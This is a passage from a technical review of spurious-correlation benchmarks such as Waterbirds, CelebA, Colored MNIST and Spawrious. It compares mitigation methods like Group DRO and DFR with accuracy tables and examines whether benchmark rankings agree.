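| Average accuracy | 18.6 ± 12.0 | 13.7 ± 9.5 | 1.9 ± 3.3 |

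The large standard deviations suggest that a rule lowers some methods' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. On CelebA, two equally good methods could easily end up ten points apart because the rule happened to suit one of them better.

Shrestha and colleagues tested this sensitivity in another way. They trained nine versions of each method with different learning rates and weight decay (the penalty on large weights), and chose among them by a weighted average of the validation accuracies:

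Acc(α) = the sum over groups of share^α × accuracy, divided by the sum of share^α

Here a group's share is the fraction of examples in it. Large groups dominate as they do in training when α = 1, all groups count equally when α = 0, and the rarest groups count most when α = −1. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most with α for reweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, the three methods that gained from cue labels. The gains in the first table of this section therefore depend on having validation data with group labels.

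On Biased MNIST, every method did best with the same learning rate and the same weak weight decay. This is unusual for Group DRO, which normally needs strong regularization to help. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that when several cues are available, methods may be most accurate with settings that let them exploit some of those cues.

Tuning also partly explains LfF's last place on CelebA. At the default setting for how strongly to bias the first network, Shrestha and colleagues measured 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on the other groups, so the method was overcorrecting. They chose a much weaker setting because it gave a better average over the four groups.

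Even on Waterbirds, the evidence that LfF helps is mixed. It beat ERM by about six points in Yang and colleagues' tests, but Kuang and colleagues, using a different measure, reported 50.0% for LfF and 56.5% for ERM. LfF's score hardly varied between their runs, so the network may have been predicting the same class for nearly every image.

### From Colored MNIST to CelebA and NICO

Since a method can fail on new data because the type of shift is different, a fairer test would compare constructed and natural datasets with the same type. Ye and colleagues made such a comparison with ERM and 15 other methods, using their distinction between diversity shift (features that occur in only one of the training and test sets) and correlation shift (features that occur in both but go with different labels). Let p describe the training data and q the test data. For a feature with separate values z, such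 as colour, their definitions become:

diversity shift = ½ × the sum of |p(z) − q(z)| over values found in only one set

correlation shift = ½ × the sum over shared values of √(p(z)q(z)) × the sum over labels of |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

In one version of Colored MNIST, 90% of red training images and 10% of red test images have label 1. The percentages are reversed for green. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8 between training and test, for a total of 1.6. If both colours are equally common, the correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6), or 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both sets. Ye and colleagues' procedure, which has to learn the features with a neural network, gave a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of zero.

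Correlation shift dominates in three of their datasets: Colored MNIST, their modified CelebA, and NICO, which contains photographs of objects in varied contexts. They count a method as better than ERM if its test accuracy is above ERM's error bar. By that standard, seven methods beat ERM on Colored MNIST, but none of those seven beat it on CelebA or NICO. Four of the seven were worse than ERM on CelebA, and three were worse on NICO.

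The table shows the three methods with the largest gains on Colored MNIST, along with Group DRO. VREx penalizes differences in loss between the training environments, and MMD penalizes differences in their feature distributions.

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| MMD | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
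| Group DRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |

RSC, which hides the features that the network relies on most during training, was the only method that beat ERM on NICO. It was worse than ERM on Colored MNIST and CelebA.

This is some of the most direct evidence against assuming that results on Colored MNIST transfer to other benchmarks, but it is weaker for CelebA than for NICO. ERM misclassifies 70% of the test images on Colored MNIST but only 13% on CelebA. The 16 methods' scores span 36 points on Colored MNIST and at most three on CelebA. The modified CelebA may be too easy to reveal differences between the methods, and the scores are overall test accuracy, which can hide differences in a small group. NICO leaves more room for improvement, but the large gains seen on Colored MNIST still disappear there.

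Ye and colleagues used a two-layer network for Colored MNIST, a pretrained ResNet-18 for CelebA and a ResNet-18 without pretraining for NICO. They selected models using data from the test distribution for Colored MNIST and CelebA, and data from a separate shifted distribution for NICO.

IRM also has a special advantage on Colored MNIST, where the two training environments differ by design in how well colour predicts the label. Natural data may not come in environments that differ in this way.

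### Recent results on the four standard datasets

Jo and colleagues compiled worst-group accuracies for all four standard datasets. The table below includes ERM and seven of the methods. AFR fits a new last layer with extra weight on examples that the ordinary model predicts poorly. LEIA keeps the trained network's features fixed and adjusts its outputs in the directions where its errors are concentrated. GIC infers the groups by comparing the training data with data in which the groups have different proportions.

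| Method | Group labels used | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| DFR | Training and validation | 59.8% | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
| AFR | Validation | 53.5% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| LEIA | Validation | 56.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| JTT | Validation | 67.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| GIC | Validation | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
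| Group DRO | Training and validation | 73.1% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| POTER | Validation | 72.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |

Most of these scores come from different teams with different training procedures, so gaps of a few points mean little. The version of DFR here fits its last layer to group-balanced training data, not to the validation set.

DFR, AFR and LEIA, which all keep the features of an ordinary network, score above 90% on Waterbirds but below 60% on Colored MNIST. Every other mitigation method with a score on Colored MNIST reaches at least 67%. The three are also among the four weakest mitigation methods on CelebA. This pattern is too large to dismiss as noise. Waterbirds results therefore overstate how well this approach works, and Colored MNIST is the better of the two constructed benchmarks as a guide to CelebA.

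A possible reason is that networks for Waterbirds are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they have useful features for the core task before training on the benchmark. ImageNet pretraining is less helpful for handwritten digits. Another possible reason, specific to AFR, is that a quarter of the labels in this version of Colored MNIST are wrong by design, and a method that emphasizes hard examples will also emphasize mislabelled ones.

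Group DRO's 73.1% on Colored MNIST also looks inconsistent with the 32.5% that Ye and colleagues measured, probably because the groups were different. Jo and colleagues define groups by label and colour, which directly identifies the images that break the correlation. Ye and colleagues built on software that uses the training environments as groups. Colour is a good predictor in both environments, so minimizing the loss in the worse one does little to stop the network from relying on colour.

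Jo and colleagues also trained four methods themselves in a more controlled test, after randomly flipping some of the training labels. KNN-RAD, the one method not yet mentioned, first corrects suspicious labels using similar examples and then retrains the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy with no labels flipped and with 30% flipped.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, 0% | CelebA, 30% | CivilComments, 0% | CivilComments, 30% |
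|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 50.1% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% | 69.6% | 62.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% | 71.0% | 63.1% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the four methods rank in the same order on Waterbirds and CelebA. POTER holds up best, falling from 90.9% to 85.3% on Waterbirds and from 90.4% to 78.2% on CelebA, while Group DRO loses more than 34 points on both. Group DRO and AFR are too close on Waterbirds for their order to mean much, but the other gaps there are large. In both datasets, a strong cue fails for a small group, and wrong labels make that group harder to find. A result from constructed data can therefore carry over to natural data when the methods differ greatly and fail for the same reason on both.

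On CivilComments, AFR, KNN-RAD and POTER score within half a point of one another. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of toxic comments, which makes the dataset closer to a class imbalance problem. When the labels were noisy, tuning on the validation data selected settings in which AFR weighted the examples almost equally. AFR then behaved much like ERM with balanced classes, which works well on this dataset but would not identify the blond men in CelebA.

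*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data into two environments according to how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. Its method scored 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, but the paper takes its baseline scores from other papers.

They also tested their rule for dividing the data separately, comparing it with a version that divides the examples by an ordinary model's loss. Their rule was 3.6 points better on Waterbirds and 1.7 points better on a version of Colored MNIST with odd and even digits. On CelebA, the two differed by 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.9.

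## Whether benchmarks agree with one another

Researchers usually test a new mitigation method on several benchmarks, and many still use the same four, as Jo and colleagues did in 2026. Averaging a method's scores across benchmarks makes sense only if the benchmarks measure roughly the same thing. If they do, a method that ranks high on one should tend to rank high on the others. Comparing full rankings of methods tests this better than comparing a single method's scores, because one method may do well on a dataset for reasons specific to that method.

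### Correlations between scores

Bell and colleagues calculated Pearson's correlation between each pair of benchmarks, using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for SubpopBench, their library of methods and datasets. The correlation is 1 if the scores on two benchmarks lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The scores cover 19 methods, with group labels available in both the training and validation data. The last column below gives the correlations without one method, MMD.

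| Pair of benchmarks | All 19 methods | Without MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Waterbirds and CivilComments | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Much of the apparent evidence against constructed benchmarks in the first column comes from one method, MMD. The two natural benchmarks, CelebA and CivilComments, agree fairly well with each other, and Waterbirds, which is constructed, agrees less with either. But MMD came fifth on Waterbirds with 83.9% and last on CelebA with 24.4%, almost 30 points below the next method. Without MMD, Waterbirds agrees with CelebA about as well as CivilComments does.

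The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ also depends on one method, DFR, which was best on Waterbirds and second from last on NICO++. Without DFR, the correlation is +0.18. Bell and colleagues rule out that either benchmark is too easy or too hard to separate the methods, because the scores vary by similar amounts on both (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points).

NICO++ is an odd benchmark to compare with Waterbirds. Its 60 classes and six contexts make 360 groups, some of which have no training images. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% in the worst group with no variation between random seeds, so that group probably contains only a few test images. DFR scored only 23.7% with group labels but 38.0% without them, the best result of any method in that setting. Balancing 360 groups presumably leaves very few images in each.

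Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement within WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts. This is only weak evidence that natural benchmarks disagree with one another, because the WILDS study evaluated just four methods, as Yang and colleagues note. A correlation over four points can easily be large or small by chance.

### Rankings without group labels

Spearman's correlation compares ranks instead of scores, so one extreme score has less influence. For n methods, it is approximately

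ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's ranks on the two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues' main table is a good place to apply it, because it covers the hardest setting, with no group labels in training or validation. The table below gives the ranks of eight of its 17 methods. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, and square-root reweighting is a milder form of reweighting.

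| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Mixup | 2.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| CRT | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| LfF | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Group DRO | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Square-root reweighting | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Resampling | 16 | 1 | 12 |
| ERM | 17 | 13 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 0.23 for Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.42 for Waterbirds and CivilComments, and 0.30 for CelebA and CivilComments. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the squared rank differences over all 17 methods add up to 627.5, so ρ is 1 − 3,765/4,896. Resampling contributes 225 of the 627.5 because it ranks next to last on Waterbirds and first on CelebA.

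In this setting, the natural pair agrees no better than the pairs that include Waterbirds, and all three correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. With 17 independent methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, and these methods are not independent, since several are variants of reweighting. LISA blends examples chosen by their groups. Without group labels it becomes ordinary Mixup, so the two have the same scores on every dataset. Leaving out LISA changes the correlations only slightly, to 0.27, 0.38 and 0.34.

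Random variation between training runs also makes the ranks less reliable. On Waterbirds, the methods ranked 11th to 15th score between 70.9% and 71.9%, and the standard deviations over their three seeds range from 0.5 to 1.7 points, so another set of seeds could easily reorder them. This noise lowers the correlation between two benchmarks even if the methods' true rankings are the same on both, so a low correlation does not prove that the benchmarks disagree.

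### How group labels change the agreement

The two analyses give very different results for the natural pair, 0.72 and 0.30. The difference comes mainly from the group labels, not the use of ranks. Yang and colleagues also published results with group labels in the validation data only and in both the training and validation data. The next table gives Spearman's correlation for the same 17 methods in all three settings.

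| Pair of benchmarks | No group labels | Validation only | Training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds and CivilComments | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

With full labels, all three pairs agree about equally well, and Waterbirds is as good a guide to CelebA as CivilComments is. This agreement is less useful than it looks, because it mostly reflects which methods make use of the labels. Nine of the 17 methods gain at least two points on Waterbirds from having group labels in training. These nine have nearly all the highest scores on each of the three benchmarks:

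| Benchmark | Nine methods that gain from training labels | Other eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.7% to 91.0% | 69.1% to 78.2% |
| CelebA | 82.4% to 90.4% | 53.0% to 83.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.6% to 73.7% | 37.4% to 71.2% |

Using group labels therefore helps on all three benchmarks, but which of the nine methods uses them best varies. Among those nine, the correlations are 0.41 for Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.03 for Waterbirds and CivilComments, and −0.30 for the natural pair, CelebA and CivilComments. With so few methods, none of these differs reliably from zero. Even so, for someone who has group labels and is choosing between, say, Group DRO and reweighting, results on one benchmark would be little help in predicting the order on another.

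Only the middle column shows a clear split between constructed and natural benchmarks. It covers the setting that many published methods are designed for, in which the training data has no group labels. Methods in this setting can balance only the classes, which works well on CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is rare. Resampling ranks third on CelebA and ties for seventh on CivilComments, but is next to last on Waterbirds.

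Validation labels also matter much less on Waterbirds than on CelebA. They changed no method's score on Waterbirds by more than 0.7 points, but on CelebA they raised DFR from 73.7% to 86.3% and resampling from 74.1% to 82.2%. This is consistent with Waterbirds having a balanced validation set, which makes accuracy by class a good substitute for accuracy by group.

MultiNLI, a natural benchmark of sentence pairs, does not agree with CelebA and CivilComments. With labels in validation only, its correlation is −0.27 with CelebA and −0.33 with CivilComments. Its three classes are equally common, so class balancing has nothing to correct. A shared shortage of one class therefore explains the agreement between CelebA and CivilComments better than their shared origin in collected data, although three natural datasets are too few to confirm this.

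*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also groups benchmarks by the kind of cue instead of its origin. It puts Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA together because their cues are simple and their correlations change strongly between training and testing. Its theory predicts that methods that use groups or match feature statistics between environments will work better on such datasets. The nine methods that gain from group labels fit this prediction, but the CelebA score of MMD, which matches features, does not.

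### Three tests of a benchmark

Disagreement between two benchmarks may mean that one of them is a poor test of spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a good one:

- **ERM failure.** An ordinary model should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracies.
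- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree most with those that are similar to it. Similarity here means having a similar K, their measure of how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task.

For the third test, they plot a benchmark's correlation with each of the others against the difference in K, fit a straight line and reverse the sign of its slope. A score of 0.41 means that agreement falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. They trained 22 methods with full group labels to obtain these results:

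| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
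| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests, and MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third. Bell and colleagues treat the remaining benchmarks, along with NICO++, as valid. They stress that they are not criticizing MultiNLI itself, since its creators did not intend it as a test of spurious correlation.

By these tests, a constructed benchmark can be as valid as a natural one. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity. Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, was included to check the procedure, since it should be as valid as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants was included as a control that should fail, because a network can hardly detect its cue, and it does fail the test of convergent validity.

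However, Waterbirds and Citybirds have the top scores partly because they are compared with each other. They contain the same birds, come from the same script and have the same K, so they probably agree closely. A point with high agreement at zero difference in K makes the fitted line steeper for both. None of the natural benchmarks has a near-copy that raises its score in this way. Waterbirds also has less discriminative power than CelebA, CheXpert or CivilComments, so small differences between methods on it mean less.

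Bell and colleagues set no fixed threshold for passing the first two tests, and the gap between passing and failing can be small. MetaShift passes on discriminative power with 2.95 points, and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that one outlying method can inflate this measure.

How well a benchmark separates methods also depends on how its builder sets up the data. In an experiment on Colored MNIST, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* compares ERM with two mitigation methods at different training set sizes. The better of the two beat ERM by 5.5 points with 500 images but by only 1.5 points with 2,000, although the order of the methods stayed the same.

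The scores for text benchmarks are less trustworthy than those for images. K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They say the two sets of K values are not comparable, and leave CivilComments out of a later test for this reason. But CivilComments and MultiNLI are the only text benchmarks in the study, so each has only one comparison with another text benchmark, and a single point cannot determine a slope. Their convergent validity scores must therefore come mostly from comparisons with image benchmarks, which makes both MultiNLI's failure and CivilComments' pass doubtful.

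A more basic problem is that the third test uses benchmarks to validate one another. Suppose every benchmark in the set had a rare class that always contained the worst group. A method could raise its score on all of them by predicting the rare class more often, without relying less on the cue. The benchmarks would agree and could pass the test without measuring what their builders intended.

A benchmark should also not agree too closely with tests of something else, a property researchers call discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks, using the scores of 53 models. Its results suggest, for example, that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, belongs with the reasoning benchmarks. The study had enough models to repeat its main analyses separately on older and newer ones, and almost all the results held in both halves. Splitting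 17 or 22 mitigation methods in the same way would leave too few in each half. Researchers could still compare Waterbirds with datasets that have a rare class but no misleading cue, which would show how much of its ranking of methods comes from class imbalance.

### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Even if benchmarks disagree, one of them may be a good guide to a particular new dataset. Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for the new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best there. They tested this on seven benchmarks from their study and on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from different parts of the world, treating each in turn as the new dataset.

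They compared this rule with two simpler ones that always select the method with the best average, which is Group DRO over all benchmarks and resampling over only the valid ones. The table shows the worst-group accuracy that each rule would have achieved.

| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Its best method | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.4% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
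| CheXpert | Citybirds | 74.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 88.5% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 71.1% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 72.3% | 80.0% | 75.9% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 35.6% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 86.7% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 59.3% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| **Average** | | 71.8% | 72.3% | 71.5% |

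Bell and colleagues count the closest benchmark as the best guide for five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie with always resampling, because following the closest benchmark also means resampling there. On the other four, following the closest benchmark beats the better of the two simple rules by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but on MetaShift it loses by 7.7 points. On average, always resampling would have been half a point better than following the closest benchmark.

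Only two rows cover transfer from a constructed benchmark to a natural dataset. On CheXpert, the method chosen using Citybirds beat Group DRO but was slightly worse than resampling. On MetaShift, the method chosen using Colored MNIST was the worst of the three by a clear margin. There is therefore very little evidence that results can safely be transferred from constructed to natural data when K matches.

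The failure on MetaShift also shows how fragile the matching can be. MetaShift's K of 0.18 differs by 0.62 from that of Colored MNIST (0.80) and by 0.65 from that of NICO++ (−0.47), so a tiny change in K would have made NICO++ the closest benchmark. Focal loss, the best method on NICO++, scored 81.5% on MetaShift in Yang and colleagues' tests with full labels. Even Colored MNIST is a poor match for MetaShift, since its K is further from MetaShift's than from that of Waterbirds.

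Most of the gains are smaller than the differences between repeated studies. Bell and colleagues followed Yang and colleagues' procedure, with the same number of hyperparameter settings and seeds, but measured 84.8% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, where Yang and colleagues had reported 78.6%. The best method on Waterbirds also changed, from DFR at 91.0% to LISA at 87.0%. This uncertainty affects any rule that chooses a method because it did best on one benchmark.

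A more cautious approach is to prefer methods that do reasonably well on all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues found that CRT, reweighting, resampling and Group DRO had high median scores and varied little between benchmarks. This is consistent with the SubpopBench rankings, in which methods using group labels did better across benchmarks but their order varied.

### Similar comparisons in other fields

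Researchers who estimate treatment effects face a similar choice between constructed and natural data. They want to know how much a drug or an advertisement changes the outcome for a particular kind of person, but each person either receives the treatment or does not, so real data never contain both outcomes for the same person. Many therefore use semi-simulated benchmarks, which combine real descriptions of people with computer-generated outcomes so that the true effect is known.

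*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared methods on 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones. The methods ranked differently on the two kinds of data, even under the same metrics. DragonNet, a specialized neural network, was among the best on the semi-simulated data, but two other families of methods had the best average ranks on the real data.

In a closer comparison, Panagopoulos used an advertising dataset with almost 14 million records and a semi-simulated version with the same people and treatments but different outcomes. Some methods did well on both, but the best method differed between them. This resembles changing the background behind the same bird, but it is less controlled because Panagopoulos also used different measures of success on the two versions. The comparison also covered only six methods.

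The real datasets also disagreed with one another. By one common measure of how well a method picks out the people who benefit most, a different method ranked first on each of four real datasets. Two of the four came from the same email marketing study, one from its campaign for men's products and the other from its campaign for women's. Simulation may therefore not explain all of the failure to transfer. CelebA and MultiNLI similarly disagree, although the spurious correlations in both are natural.

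An older and much larger comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some test sets were synthetic, with noise, blur, simulated weather or deliberately misleading pixel changes. Others were natural, such as newly collected photographs and successive video frames.

They first had to remove the effect of general accuracy, because models that do better on the standard test set also tend to do better on shifted ones. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted data but loses far more. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

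effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − the accuracy expected from the model's standard accuracy

Expected accuracy on the shifted data is estimated from models trained without any special method for robustness. If such models typically scored 80% on the shifted data when their standard accuracy was 90%, a model with the same standard accuracy that scored 76% on the shifted data would have an effective robustness of −4 points.

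Once general accuracy was accounted for, robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Like group labels in SubpopBench, general accuracy can make two tests appear to agree even when the differences that remain after accounting for it do not match.

Models trained to resist deliberate changes to pixels were one exception. On two sets of video frames, they had an effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, meaning they were that much more accurate than their standard test accuracy would predict. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the same frames by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

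Later work qualifies these conclusions. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that its selected sets of corruptions predicted natural robustness better on average than ImageNet-C, the usual collection, although they did worse for ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set. The comparison somewhat favours the new sets because the researchers tuned the selection to correlate with natural benchmarks. Still, it suggests that when one set of synthetic tests predicts natural robustness poorly, another may do better.

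In many natural benchmarks, accuracy on the original data predicts accuracy on the shifted data almost perfectly, and ordinary training often gives the best results. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this happens because most of these datasets lack a shift that makes reliance on a spurious cue harmful. If a constructed benchmark disagrees with such a dataset, the natural dataset may be the worse test of spurious correlation.

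Averaging over a mixed test set may also cause the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that the close relation between original and shifted accuracy can arise from combining different kinds of examples. Their method finds coherent subsets of the shifted data, which helps reveal unlabelled failures much as group labels reveal known ones. A natural dataset that seems to contain no harmful spurious correlation may still contain one in a subset that nobody has annotated.

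## Constructed benchmarks with more realistic scenes or several cues

Waterbirds has two classes, one intended cue, and birds pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs. Since 2023, several teams have built benchmarks that remove one or more of these simplifications but still control the correlation. These benchmarks reveal failures that do not appear on Waterbirds, but their rankings of methods are not consistently closer to the CelebA ranking than the Waterbirds ranking is.

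### Scenes from an image generator

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Their prompts also varied the dog's fur, its pose and the time of day. A captioning model described each picture, and they discarded any whose caption lacked important words such as "dog". The generator draws the dog and the scene together, so there are no pasted edges. Unlike Waterbirds and CelebA, *Spawrious* has classes of equal size, so a method cannot gain by predicting a rare class more often.

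The suite has two designs, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. The table shows the backgrounds in the hard versions.

| Breed | One-to-one, main training background | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountains | Beach, snow | Desert, mountains |
| Dachshund | Mountains | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountains |
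| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Desert, mountains | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Desert, mountains | Beach, snow |

In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own main background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds show a beach. In the many-to-many design, two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share another two. Snowy training images therefore never show labradors or corgis, but a network still has to use features of the dog to distinguish bulldogs from dachshunds. A classifier that used only the background would score zero on either test.

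No combination of breed and background in the Spawrious test set appears in the training data. By Yang and colleagues' classification, Spawrious therefore combines spurious correlation with unseen attributes, a problem that existing methods hardly reduce. Reweighting cannot help a group with no training examples. In the many-to-many design, the groups that do appear in training are also equal in size, so reweighting them by size would change nothing.

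Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by the accuracy of an ordinary model, mostly after a random search over combinations. They offer no theory of why some combinations are harder. The next table shows test accuracy for a ResNet-50, and the last two columns show averages over all six datasets. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE all penalize differences in feature distributions between environments.

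| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard | Average, ResNet-50 | Average, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3% | 53.1% | 58.7% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% | 63.5% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 67.8% | 60.9% | 71.9% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| CausIRL | 80.4% | 63.2% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| MMD-AAE | 72.7% | 59.4% | 54.4% | 70.2% | 71.9% |

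All six methods reached 98% to 99% on new images with the training correlation, so the low scores come from the changed backgrounds. But the difficulty levels and the ranking of the methods depend on the network. ERM, CORAL and CausIRL scored lower on the medium many-to-many dataset than on the hard one when they used ResNet-50. MMD-AAE had the best average with the smaller network and almost the worst with the larger one. The later workshop version, *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same six datasets.

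An image generator could also introduce a new cue if it left a trace specific to one breed, for example by tending to draw corgis with an unusual texture. A trace left in every picture cannot predict the breed, just as pasted edges in Waterbirds cannot predict the bird. Because the test images come from the same generator, a breed-specific trace would also predict the breed there and make scores too high compared with real photographs. This risk is hypothetical. Accuracy on generated images alone cannot reveal it, but testing the trained networks on real photographs of the four breeds could.

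### Two cues in one picture

Spawrious varies only the background, whereas real photographs often contain several cues. Biased MNIST has seven cues, but its images are drawn. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars from photographs. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image has two cues, the background and an added object. The researchers pasted a car onto a street or country scene and placed an object, such as a fireplug or a cow, on the right.

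In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of one another. Both cues match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is about ten of the roughly 4,000 training images per class. When the two cues agree, they match the car 99.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls below its level on the training mix of groups when one or both cues are misleading. The "cue labels" column shows which labels each method used in training.

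| Method | Cue labels | Accuracy on training mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| JTT, one epoch | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
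| JTT, two epochs | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

Group DRO with background labels nearly closes the background gap but more than doubles the object gap. With object labels, the reverse happens. This side effect can't be seen in a benchmark with only one cue, but it could matter for natural data, where someone may have labels for only one of several cues.

JTT trains without cue labels, and the length of its first training run determines which cue it corrects. After one epoch (one pass through the data), an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, where chance would give 50%. After two epochs, both figures were between 71% and 72%. The first model's mistakes are therefore mostly on images with misleading backgrounds after one epoch, but less so after two.

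Labels for both cues help much more, but using them can lower accuracy. Discarding images until all eight groups were equal would leave only about 80 images, and this method's accuracy on the training mix fell to 71.1%. Li and colleagues did better with a method that swaps backgrounds and objects during training and fits a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Its three gaps were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires knowing which kinds of cue to edit.

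### Why correcting one cue can hurt

Li and colleagues describe the side effect as greater reliance on the remaining cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that accuracy can fall even if the network gives that cue the same weight as before. In Alavi's simplified model, each feature votes for a class with a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is how often the feature agrees with the label in training. The prediction is correct if the votes for the right class outweigh those against it.

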